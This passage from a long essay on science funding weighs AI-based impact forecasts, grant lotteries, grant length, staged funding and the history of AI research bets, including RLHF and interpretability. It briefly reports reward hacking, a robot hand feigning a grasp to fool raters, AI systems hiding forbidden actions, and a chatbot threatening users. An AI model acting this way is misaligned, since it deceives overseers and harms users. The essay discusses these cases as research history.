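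In another experiment, models generated a year of imaginary papers, adding each batch to the literature before writing the next. The imaginary papers were less varied than real papers from the same period, and over time they became more like the models' earlier output.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCIIMPACT*, simplified the task by asking models which of two papers, or of two pieces of software or data, had the greater impact. Their 215,928 pairs cover 19 fields and seven kinds of impact, such as citations, prizes, patents and downloads. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 64.2%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 58.9% before training on examples of the task and 68.5% after. The trained model was right about 84% of the time on prizes, 70% on citations and 64% on patents.

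The models' 70% is well above the NIH panels' 54%, but the models had an easier task. They were given abstracts of finished papers, and the more-cited paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other. Fang and colleagues compared proposals that the panels had already placed in the top fifth. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that their test doesn't purely measure forecasting, because a model's training data may have included famous papers. This is a particular concern for Nobel Prizes, where trained models were right about 90% of the time. They reply that training on the task would have helped little if the models had relied mostly on memorized information. This is reasonable, but training might also make a model better at using what it has memorized.

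Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, asked models to write proposals, which are closer to what a funder sees. Each model worked from a research question and some earlier papers. Another model compared the proposal with papers from the following year's main machine learning conferences and gave the closest match a score out of 100. The best model averaged 63.0 with ordinary instructions and 69.7 after training on examples from the previous year. Three experts compared 60 of its proposals with plans based on published human papers. By majority vote, they preferred the model's proposal in 25 cases and the human plan in 25, and called the other ten a tie.

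The research questions were taken from the later papers, with the key ideas removed. Before training, the same model scored 62.6 when given only the question and 51.3 when given only the earlier papers. Much of the apparent foresight therefore came from being given a question that somebody would soon ask, and choosing the question is most of a funder's job.

Wang and colleagues point out that their score favours mainstream and incremental work. An original proposal that nobody takes up the next year gets a low score even if it's excellent. The test also covers only one year of one field. Ajith and colleagues call citations a limited signal of impact. Zhu and colleagues warn about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it. If funders used such predictions to award grants, applicants would learn to write abstracts that score well, and research might become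 less varied.

Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the scores will probably rise. But a better model won't solve the problem of choosing what to predict. A model trained on first-year citations will get better at predicting them, and it would have given a low score to every paper in the table of sleeping beauties.

### Drawing lots and backing a dissenter

If panels can't rank the good proposals, they could identify them without ranking them. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers pick out the top 20% of applications and that the NIH then choose among these at random or according to its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants. Reviewers would save time, and applicants near the cut-off would no longer be rejected because of small score differences that mean very little.

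A lottery would still reduce citations. Suppose a funder can pay for half the applications in the top 20%. Its grants would have an average percentile of 5 if it chose by score and 10 if it drew lots. At 9.6 citations per percentile point, the lottery would lose 48 citations per grant, or about a sixth of the average. Li and Agha's figure for grants from the same panel and year implies a loss of about 10%. The loss is noticeable even though the scores explain only 1% of the variance. A funder could avoid part of it by guaranteeing money to applications with the very best scores and drawing lots among the rest, since Fang and colleagues found a clear citation advantage only for scores of 2 or better.

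Fang and colleagues argued for a lottery because of the weakness of scores, but they had no lottery results to show that it leads to better science. A lottery would, however, make the effects of funding much easier to measure. Winners and losers differ only by chance, so a funder can compare what the two groups go on to do. Ordinary grant decisions don't allow this comparison, because the winners had better scores to begin with.

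Another idea is to look for proposals that divide reviewers, since these may be risky plans with a large possible payoff, and an average score hides the disagreement. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, tested this on 227 biomedical grants, most scored by about ten reviewers. The grants with the best average scores received about twice the usual number of citations for their field and year. Disagreement did not predict citations, whether measured by the standard deviation of the scores or by the gap between the highest and the lowest. They also found no sign that divisive proposals led to more failures and more big successes.

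The sample can't settle the question because it includes only funded grants, and just 11% of applications won funding. Nearly all the disagreement in it came from proposals that most reviewers liked and one or two marked down. If only one reviewer was enthusiastic, the proposal's average score was too low for funding. Barnett and colleagues note that some funders give each reviewer a wildcard, which secures funding for one application whatever the others think. The virologist's ten-year project might well need one, and only a funder that has paid for many such projects could find out whether lone enthusiasts tend to be right.

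## Are long, risky projects more fruitful than short ones?

The virologist's ten-year project is long, risky and novel, but a project can have one of these properties without the others. People who argue for ambitious research often treat the three as one. A study that follows ten thousand nurses for twenty years is long, but it will very probably produce useful data, and epidemiologists have run many like it. Testing an old drug against a new virus may take a few weeks and will probably fail. A funder who offers longer grants to encourage more original work could therefore get longer projects that are no more original.

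### Scientists with time to fail

The best-known evidence for long-term funding comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that funds scientists rather than projects. It tolerates early failure, judges scientists on their long-run results and lets them change direction. Most of their colleagues depend on NIH grants, which are shorter, tie scientists to stated aims and are hard to renew after a failure.

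*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 investigators appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The study gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the investigators before appointment, then compared how much each group's output changed afterwards. The investigators published about 40% more papers than would be expected from the comparison, and nearly twice as many in the top 1% by citations. They also published about a third more flops, meaning papers that, adjusted for age, were cited less than the same scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment.

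The investigators published 40% more papers in total and a third more flops, so the share of their papers that flopped hardly changed. The share in the top 1% rose by about two-fifths. People often cite the flops as evidence that the investigators took more risks. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit good scientists having more money to spend.

Selection could explain part of the difference. Weighting adjusts only for what appears in a scientist's record, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute may have spotted people who were about to do their best work anyway, much as NIH panels notice things in proposals that applicants' records don't show. Selection probably isn't the whole explanation, because better scientists would presumably flop less often, and these investigators flopped about as often as before. Their work also moved into new topics after the appointment.

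Even if the appointments caused the improvement, nobody knows how much of it came from the extra years. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, point out that Howard Hughes also doesn't ask for preliminary results or expect early ones. The appointments also bring more money than a typical NIH grant and considerable prestige, which helps attract able students.

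### What a longer grant changes

Howard Hughes has since extended its terms from five years to seven, on the grounds that stable support lets researchers take more risk. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) tested this idea in a survey of 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities. Each professor imagined receiving a grant of a random size, between $100,000 and $2 million, and a random length, between two and ten years. They then chose the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five. Of the professors, 53% chose pursuing riskier projects and 36% chose working faster.

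Professors were assigned long or short grants at random, so selection can't explain the differences between the two groups. Those with longer grants were less likely to say they would speed up their work, but on average they were no more likely to choose riskier projects. Only tenured professors became more willing to take risks. For each 2.7-fold increase in grant length, the effect on their willingness was about 10 percentage points greater than the effect on other professors. Since the average effect was close to zero, extending a grant from five years to seven would move only about 2 in 100 tenured professors towards riskier work. Money in year seven may come too late to help a young scientist who faces a tenure decision in three years.

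Larger hypothetical grants didn't encourage exploration either. Professors offered them were more likely to expand existing projects and less likely to start in new directions. In a second exercise, the average professor would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year on a grant, when the median grant at these universities was $300,000 over three years.

These answers concern an imaginary grant, and only 3% of the people who were sent the survey completed it, though they resembled the rest in publications and funding. A Howard Hughes appointment is also a much bigger change than two more years on one grant, since it can support most of a laboratory's work and the institute may renew it. The survey therefore doesn't contradict the earlier study, but it suggests that a funder who only lengthens its grants will get little extra risk-taking from the people it already supports. Myers and Tham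 think grant design matters more for who applies. Longer grants could attract scientists who already want to do slow work, which might be what the funder wants.

### Novel papers and late recognition

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and scored it higher when the combination was harder to make. In a summary for Social Science Space, they report that the spread of citations was 15% wider for highly novel papers than for others, and that highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of reaching the top 1% by citations in their field and year.

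That advantage is large in relative terms, but it raises a highly novel paper's chance of being a big hit (in the top 1%) only from about 1% to 1.4%. Novel papers also had 26% higher odds of being cited by another big hit than comparable papers with equally many citations, so part of their value may be in the work they help others do.

According to the team's article for VoxEU, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first few years, and became significantly more likely only when citations were counted over at least nine years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals than expected. A funder that judges a three-year grant by its citations at the end will therefore tend to undervalue the papers most likely to become highly cited later.

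Able scientists may be more likely to write novel papers, so their ability could explain some of the advantage. The data also leave out novel projects that never led to a paper. And we can infer little from slow recognition about how long the work should take. If a chemist spent six months on a novel paper and waited a decade for anyone to cite it, evaluating the work later would help, but a longer grant would not.

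Work can also be new to the scientist without being new to the world. Franzoni and Veugelers report that Hill and colleagues found a "pivot penalty", meaning that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact the new work has. This penalty seems to have grown over time. It gives a funder some reason to prefer a virologist with an unusual idea about vaccines to a physicist with the same idea, though outsiders sometimes see what specialists miss.

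### Does the gamble pay?

Someone deciding whether to take a risk needs to know the average result over all attempts, including failures. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, tried to estimate this for biomedical chemistry from almost 6.5 million abstracts. In their terms, a "repeat" project studies only previously examined relationships between chemicals. A "new" project connects known chemicals for the first time, and a "jump" introduces a chemical new to the literature.

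Riskier projects earned more citations if they led to a paper. The last column below shows the chance of publication that the other projects would need to match the expected citations of a repeat project. It assumes that the repeat project has a 90% chance of publication, which is an invented figure.

| Project | Average citations per paper | Chance of publication needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 90% |
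| New | 11.00 | 69% |
| Jump | 12.90 | 58% |

Foster and colleagues conclude that the extra citations don't make up for the risk, because they think it unlikely that risky projects succeed often enough. They couldn't check this, because their data didn't include projects that never produced a paper. If jumps succeed 30% of the time, a scientist can expect 3.9 citations from each attempt, compared with 7.5 from a repeat. An ordinary scientist could expect even fewer from a jump if it is mainly the most able scientists who attempt them and raise the average.

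A funder with hundreds of projects can absorb failures that would ruin one scientist's career, but backing many projects doesn't raise their average result. If jumps have a lower average result than repeats, a funder who backs a hundred jumps will reliably do worse than one who backs a hundred repeats. The case for jumps therefore has to be that a rare breakthrough is worth far more than its citations suggest. A paper with ten times the usual citations would have to be worth perhaps fifty or a hundred ordinary papers. That is plausible for something like the discovery of penicillin, but citation data can't confirm it.

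Prizewinners introduce new chemicals more often than other scientists. This is weak evidence that taking risks leads to prizewinning work, since talent may produce both the prizes and the confidence to take risks, and scientists whose risks failed aren't among the winners.

Funders' caution makes risky projects look more fruitful than they would if more of them were funded. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, novel proposals were 7–9% less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average review score, according to a study that Franzoni and Veugelers summarise. If novel proposals are held to a higher standard, those that are funded will tend to be unusually good, and a funder who lowered the standard shouldn't expect the additional projects to do as well.

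### Programmes for high-risk research

Several funders have set up programmes for risky work, and evaluations of them have begun to appear. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025) examines the European Research Council, which the European Commission founded in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" science. Applicants with a record of highly novel papers were less likely to win a grant. Franzoni and Veugelers report that winning didn't lead senior scientists to produce more novel work. Younger winners did publish more novel work than younger losers, but partly because the losers moved to safer topics, perhaps to improve their chances when they applied again. Comparing winners with rejected applicants can therefore overstate how much a grant encourages novelty.

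Austria's 1000 Ideas programme comes closer to a test of risk without length. Its grants last 24 months and pay at most €175,000, whereas the Austrian Science Fund's ordinary projects last 48 months. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, evaluated it on the fund's behalf. They found little average effect on citations, but the spread was wider. These are the standard deviations of citation impact in the years after the funding decision, adjusted for field and for each scientist's usual level:

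| Applicants | Ordinary programme | 1000 Ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Funded | 2.45 | 3.01 |
| Not funded | 2.52 | 2.97 |

Vingre and colleagues attribute the wider spread to the funding, because the difference between the two programmes is statistically significant only among funded applicants. The table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that 1000 Ideas attracts scientists whose results vary more anyway. Unfunded applicants to 1000 Ideas had almost as wide a spread as the winners, and the gap between the programmes is nearly as large in the second row as in the first.

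The evaluation found that winners later combined fields in more unusual ways than rejected applicants did. But the comparison has the same weakness as the European one, since some rejected applicants may have become more cautious. The fund draws lots among some of the proposals its jury considers worth funding, which could eventually allow a much fairer comparison, but too few applicants have gone through the lottery so far.

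About a fifth of the winners who answered a survey said that a major approach or hypothesis had failed. Since 45% of the projects were still running, that is nearly two in five of the finished projects. This rate is believable for risky research, but the scientists were judging their own work, and many added that they had learned something valuable. In one successful project, switching off a single gene raised the survival of mice with cerebral malaria from 0% to 100%.

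The evaluators also credit the programme with attracting three euros of later funding for every euro spent. This ratio relies on a database in which scientists and their institutions reported €47.5 million of later funding. In the survey, winners reported only €6.2 million, or about €10 million after scaling up for the 38% who didn't reply. That is less than the €16.3 million the programme had cost. The evaluators suspect that the database includes grants only loosely connected to the original projects. Later grants are also only a sign that other funders were interested, and the science may still produce nothing useful.

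Other programmes have less evidence behind them. The Human Frontier Science Program (2026), which funds international teams in the life sciences, said in a press release that an independent evaluation had found it important in advancing novel, high-risk research. In *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*, Grove (2026) asked how the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), then three years old, could prove its worth. If novel papers need nine years to show their advantage, citations won't show whether ARIA has succeeded until the 2030s.

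Under a programme that ran from 1990 to 2006, staff at the US National Science Foundation could award small grants for exploratory projects without outside review. An evaluation that Franzoni and Veugelers cite found the programme highly successful at producing transformative research, yet staff used only a small part of the money available. They may have been too timid, or they may have picked only the ideas they were surest of, in which case spending the rest would have brought poorer results.

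### Finding out sooner

Researchers on short projects learn quickly when they are wrong, an advantage that none of these comparisons measures. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt made little progress for over a year and then, after changing how he approached projects, finished one every four months on average. He used to begin with the easy parts. When he reached the hard part and found it couldn't be done, he had to abandon most of the earlier work.

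Steinhardt now advises researchers to start with whatever gives the most information per unit of time, which favours steps that are quick to try and likely to fail. If a failure is equally likely to show up at any moment while someone is working on a step, the steps should go in order of their failure rate, highest first:

Failure rate = ln(1 ÷ chance of success) ÷ time needed

Suppose the virologist's method requires a new animal laboratory, which takes three years to build and has a 95% chance of success. The method also requires a designed protein that provokes an immune response, which takes six months to test and has a 40% chance of success. The failure rate is about 0.02 a year for the laboratory and 1.8 a year for the protein. Testing the protein first gives a 60% chance of avoiding three years of wasted building, while building the laboratory first gives only a 5% chance of avoiding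 six months of wasted tests.

It's even better to do a quick check of every step before finishing any of them. A programmer can replace a difficult component with a fake one that, for example, looks up the right answers, to see whether the rest of the system would work if the real component existed. Steinhardt still wants people to try unlikely ideas, and he thinks that ruling out bad ones quickly lets a researcher try more of them. But he warns that a failed experiment often rules out just one of a thousand ways to carry out an idea, so it's worth finding out why it failed.

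His evidence is mostly his own experience, and he made other changes at the same time. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how structural biology labs allocate their effort, offers some support. Its simulations suggest that the labs would have produced substantially less and received fewer citations if they hadn't explored uncertain options partly to learn from them.

Funders can apply the same idea by paying in stages. For example, a project that costs 10 and has a 10% chance of a payoff of 150 has an expected payoff of 15, so funding it outright has a net value of 5. If the funder can reliably tell after spending the first 2 whether the project will work, it spends the other 8 only if it will, which is one time in ten. The expected cost falls to 2.8 and the net value rises to 15 − 2.8 = 12.2.

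The gain comes entirely from being able to stop. If the funder learns nothing from spending the first 2 units, the project still has a 10% chance of success, and spending 8 more for an expected payoff of 15 is always better than giving up. The total cost is then 10 again, and the net value is back to 5. If the uninformative test is added to the original cost of 10, the net value drops to 3.

Real tests fall somewhere in between, and a good idea may look bad at first. Here is what happens if the test stops nine in ten of the projects that would fail, but also half of those that would succeed:

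| Early test | Chance of continuing | Expected payoff | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 10% | 15 | 2.8 | 12.2 |
| Uninformative | 100% | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Stops 90% of bad projects and 50% of good ones | 14% | 7.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

For somebody with a single project and enough money to finish it, the imperfect test is slightly worse than no test. A funder with 1,000 units and a long queue of similar projects would still do better with it. Without a test, the funder could pay for 100 projects and get ten successes on average. With the imperfect test, the funder could start about 320 projects and get 16 successes. The reliable test would raise the number of successes to about 36.

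Venture capitalists fund companies in stages, as does DARPA, the US defence research agency. Franzoni and Veugelers think this works best when a project can start small, run quick tests or meet clear milestones. Such projects are the exception in the natural sciences, because much research needs expensive equipment and a lot of effort before anyone learns anything. The twenty-year study of nurses would also be hard to stage, because its main result depends on people growing old.

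Staged funding can also discourage the risk-taking it is meant to make possible. A scientist who expects the funder to stop after the first setback will prefer a project that is unlikely to have one. NIH renewals already work a little like this. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) measured the riskiness of NIH grants in four ways and found that riskier grants had markedly lower renewal rates on all four. Franzoni and Veugelers put the difference at between 4% and 9.5%, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. Some of those decisions may have been right, since risky projects do fail, but the scientists would still have learned to be careful next time.

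This seems to conflict with the Howard Hughes approach of tolerating early failure. A funder could reconcile them by stopping the project but continuing to pay the scientist. What the funder checked at each stage would also matter. A laboratory can establish in months whether the virologist's protein provokes an immune response, whereas citations at that point would mostly show whether other scientists already thought the idea sensible.

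### Goals and stepping stones

Paying in stages requires some way to tell whether a project is getting closer to its goal. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that this is usually impossible for very ambitious goals, because the discoveries that make such a goal possible, which they call stepping stones, tend not to resemble it. Early electronic computers depended on vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio and telephones. A nineteenth-century inventor who wanted to build a computer and judged ideas by how much they looked like one would have had little reason to work on vacuum tubes.

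Lehman and Stanley's argument grew out of experiments with simulated robots in mazes. In one maze, they had a program breed robots by selecting those that ended up nearest the exit. The robots kept getting stuck in dead ends near the exit but walled off from it, and only 3 of 40 runs succeeded. When the program instead selected robots that ended up somewhere new, robots reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs, even though the program didn't reward them for approaching it.

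The maze favoured novelty because it was small and enclosed, so a robot that kept doing new things would eventually have nowhere new to go but the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened a gap in the outer wall, robots could keep doing new things by wandering away, and both methods failed in nearly every run. Research is similarly unbounded. Stanley and Lehman would reply that scientists should follow what is interesting, not just anything new. But somebody has to judge what is interesting, and a funder who does so is still making a forecast, though a less explicit one.

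Planned successes are the obvious test of Stanley and Lehman's argument. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing, and American astronauts achieved it in 1969. Stanley and Lehman can answer that rockets and orbital flight already existed, so the goal was only a few steps away, and they accept that planning works in such cases. But any goal looks near once somebody has reached it. Unless someone can say in advance which goals are too far off, no planned success could count against their argument.

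Gravitational waves are a harder case for Stanley and Lehman to explain. The physicist Rainer Weiss designed a laser detector in detail in 1972, and a much larger detector of the same basic kind recorded the first waves in 2015. For more than forty years physicists aimed at one goal and could measure their progress, because each improvement let them detect smaller movements. Still, the laser was a stepping stone in Stanley and Lehman's sense, since nobody invented it to look for gravitational waves.

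The atomic bomb also came from a mixture of unplanned discovery and planned work. In 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, expecting to find heavier elements, and discovered that the nucleus had split. No one trying to build a bomb would have known to ask for that experiment. Once physicists understood the result, a huge and tightly planned project built the weapon within seven years of the discovery. Planning doesn't always succeed, though. The United States declared war on cancer in 1971 but did not find the cure that some of the campaign's supporters hoped for by 1976. Like Flexner's story about Maxwell, these are famous cases picked with hindsight, so they can't show how often ambitious plans succeed.

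They do suggest asking whether anyone can measure progress towards the goal yet. The virologist probably can, because a design method that works on one family of viruses is some evidence that it will work on the next, and a funder could reasonably pay for one family at a time. A biologist who hopes that studying an obscure microbe will one day transform medicine has no comparable evidence. A funder would have to support that work because the microbe is worth understanding, or because the biologist has a good record of noticing things.

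## How have past bets on AI research directions turned out?

AI research is only about seventy years old, so someone choosing between directions in it has less history to go on than the virologist's funder. Still, a few directions are old enough that we can compare how they turned out with what people expected. Most neglected directions stay neglected, but the four cases below, like the moon landing and the atomic bomb, are famous ones picked with hindsight.

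### Neural networks

A neural network is made of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strength, or weight, of each connection. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented an early neural network called the perceptron. The New York Times then reported that the US Navy expected such machines to walk, talk and be aware that they existed.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights can't do some very simple tasks. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each either on or off, with weights *a* and *b*. It fires when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold, *t*. To make it fire when exactly one input is on, the weights have to meet these conditions:

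- Neither input on, so no firing: 0 ≤ t
- One input on, so firing: a > t and b > t
- Both inputs on, so no firing: a + b ≤ t

If *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, and *t* isn't negative, then their sum is also greater than *t*, which breaks the last condition. A second layer solves the problem, because an extra unit can detect when both inputs are on and cancel the signal. Minsky and Papert's theorems were right, but they were wrong to suspect that adding layers would prove "sterile", though they thought researchers should find out.

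Most AI researchers spent the 1970s on programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which trains neural networks with several layers by working out how much each weight contributed to an error. Banks later used neural networks to read cheques, but many researchers still preferred other methods. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won an image recognition contest with a neural network. Its top five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. All the leading AI models are now neural networks.

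Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it's no better than its rivals. An idea can also look like a failure until suitable hardware exists. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and graphics chips, which companies developed for video games, can do many of those multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google team trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 ordinary machines. A year later, a team from Stanford and the chipmaker Nvidia trained one of the same size on three machines with graphics chips.

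A careful forecaster could have predicted part of this. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. That implies 18 doublings by 2012, or roughly a 260,000-fold increase. It would have been much harder to foresee that video game players would pay for the right kind of chip, or that the internet would supply more than a million labelled photographs to train on.

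A forecaster who foresaw all this in 1970 might still have advised against a large programme, because the computers it needed were decades away. Modest support for a few researchers would probably have produced the training methods in time. Several people discovered versions of backpropagation independently, so any one of them made little difference to its discovery.

Nobody can rerun history with different chips, so it's hard to say how much of the result was luck. An idea that can use the cheapest kind of computing has a real advantage while that kind stays cheap. A bet on hardware can also fail. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year programme to build computers specialised for logical reasoning, but ordinary computers overtook them. Hooker warns that chips designed for particular tasks are now making it increasingly costly to try ideas that don't suit them. A good idea may therefore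 get poor early results because it runs badly on today's AI chips.

### Two plans for alignment

By 2014 a few researchers wanted to begin work on alignment long before the systems it was for existed, but they disagreed about where to start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, chose agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are in an idealised agent. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who wrote its research agenda that year, expected that engineers would need a theory of reliable reasoning before they could safely build a system much more intelligent than people.

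One problem MIRI worked on was uncertainty about mathematics. Before anyone calculates the trillionth digit of pi, it seems sensible to give a 10% chance that it's a 7. But ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs, so the probability should be 0% or 100%. Another problem, embedded agency, arises because textbook models place the agent outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. A real AI runs on a computer in the same world it reasons about, and its actions can change that computer.

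*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, based its problems on the machine learning of its time. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might break a vase because nobody had told it not to, or hide a mess because it received a reward for not seeing one. Hiding the mess is an example of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Other problems included how to supervise a system when checking everything it does is impractical, and how to make it behave sensibly in situations unlike its training.

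MIRI's agenda produced some substantial mathematics. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to unproved statements and improves them over time. They proved that no efficient betting strategy could make unlimited profits from the method's mistakes while risking only a limited amount. But the method is far too slow to use, and developers haven't built their systems on it. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In the expected-impact formula, MIRI had become pessimistic about *T*, the chance of being ready.

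The problems in the 2016 paper, by contrast, have become everyday concerns for AI developers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists reward hacking among the behaviours that researchers can now study in real models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes AI systems that had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Amodei and colleagues had named the right kind of problem, but it is still there ten years later.

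It's easy to give the 2016 paper too much credit. Engineers would have run into reward hacking even if nobody had written about it, so the paper mainly got some people working on it earlier. It also didn't predict the form AI would take, since its main example was a robot and the systems that spread first were chatbots. The work's popularity with developers doesn't show that it makes catastrophe less likely. MIRI's researchers were concerned with systems far more capable than people, which nobody had built when they set their agenda.

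A careful forecaster in 2016 had good reason to expect that the next important systems would be trained neural networks. They already led in image recognition, and that March one had beaten Lee Sedol, among the world's best players of the board game Go. This favoured research that people could test on neural networks. Theorists were less likely to see their work used soon, though this didn't show that theory was unnecessary.

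### Learning from human preferences

Paul Christiano, who also worked on the 2016 paper, bet on a simpler idea, in which people rate what an AI system does and the system learns to do what they rate highly. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he recalls that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought this was impractical because human judgements were too expensive.

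He and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested it in 2017. A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score that predicted those choices:

Chance of preferring A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The robot then practised whatever earned a high score. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

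Christiano was right that the method could work but too optimistic about when. He planned to apply it to language models by the first half of 2018, a schedule he says was about two and a half times too short. A first attempt in mid-2017 wasn't promising enough to expand. He also expected more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start giving interesting results with a medium-sized version of GPT-3, but he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

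OpenAI then used human feedback to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Research that had begun as safety work became part of a hugely popular product, which started an argument about whether the research had done more harm than good. Christiano defended it on a forum run by Oliver Habryka, who replied that human feedback was the main difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. Habryka thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

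Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. But Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano could accept. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka attributed at least half of that effect to human feedback, which would mean the method brought powerful AI at least four to eight weeks closer. Christiano thought a convenient chat window and free access mattered more than human feedback. He put the effect of all his own work on human feedback and early language models at a few days.

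The two estimates are fairly close for such a heated argument, and neither rests on much evidence. Soon afterwards, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening and insulting its users. Habryka took this as a sign that human feedback had been essential to ChatGPT, because he believed Microsoft had trained its chatbot without human feedback. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly. Both relied on outsiders' guesses about how Microsoft had made the chatbot.

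They also disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Christiano says that somebody was bound to develop the method once it became commercially useful, so the harm was small. Habryka noticed that people made this argument while also defending the work for its direct benefit, which the same reasoning makes small. Christiano answers that having the method early let researchers start sooner on harder problems. He concedes that much of that later work didn't succeed with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with better models, so researchers could perhaps have waited. He calls this the most convincing argument against his work having had much impact. Nobody in the exchange estimated the benefit in weeks or any other unit that would allow a comparison with the harm.

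Habryka says he argued for two years before ChatGPT that human feedback would remove an obstacle to selling AI. As he remembers it, Christiano replied that if this were true, more people whose job was to improve AI products would already be working on it. Christiano's reasoning is a sensible default, but on Habryka's account of ChatGPT it was wrong in this case. It will also tend to be wrong about the ideas that a funder of neglected research hopes to find.

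One of the method's weaknesses was visible from the start. In an early experiment at OpenAI, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* cites this as an example of how rewarding human approval can encourage deception. Developers still train models partly on human preferences, and the misbehaviour that Lindsey describes shows that this training doesn't make models reliably honest, though it may well have prevented other bad behaviour.

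### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model to explain its behaviour. Many of them hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The main obstacle was superposition, in which a network uses combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". With 512 neurons, there are more than 130,000 such pairs. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) described what researchers hoped to achieve if they could overcome superposition.

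Later that year, sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list, in the hope that each feature will stand for one concept. It learns by making this total as small as possible:

Loss = reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features

A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read but less accurate. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on the technique. Researchers measured progress largely by how accurate the reconstruction was for a given number of features.

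In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, members of that team, reported a different kind of test. They tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including disguised ones. They trained detectors on some disguises and tested them on others. Detectors based on a few features should have done well on the new disguises, because they were less able to pick up coincidences in the training examples.

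The autoencoder's features did worse than a linear probe, one of the simplest methods, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. The probe was nearly perfect even on new disguises. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about twenty could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new disguises, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The features did help the team find misleading differences in its data, such as prompts that ended in brackets, though simpler methods might have found them too.

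Others had similar trouble, so the failure is less likely to be bad luck on a single task. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, another group says it was repeatedly excited by good results that disappeared once it found a strong, simple method to compare them with. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of the four designs it tested found only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore do fairly well at reconstruction, the measure researchers had been improving, and still miss nearly all the features it was supposed to find.

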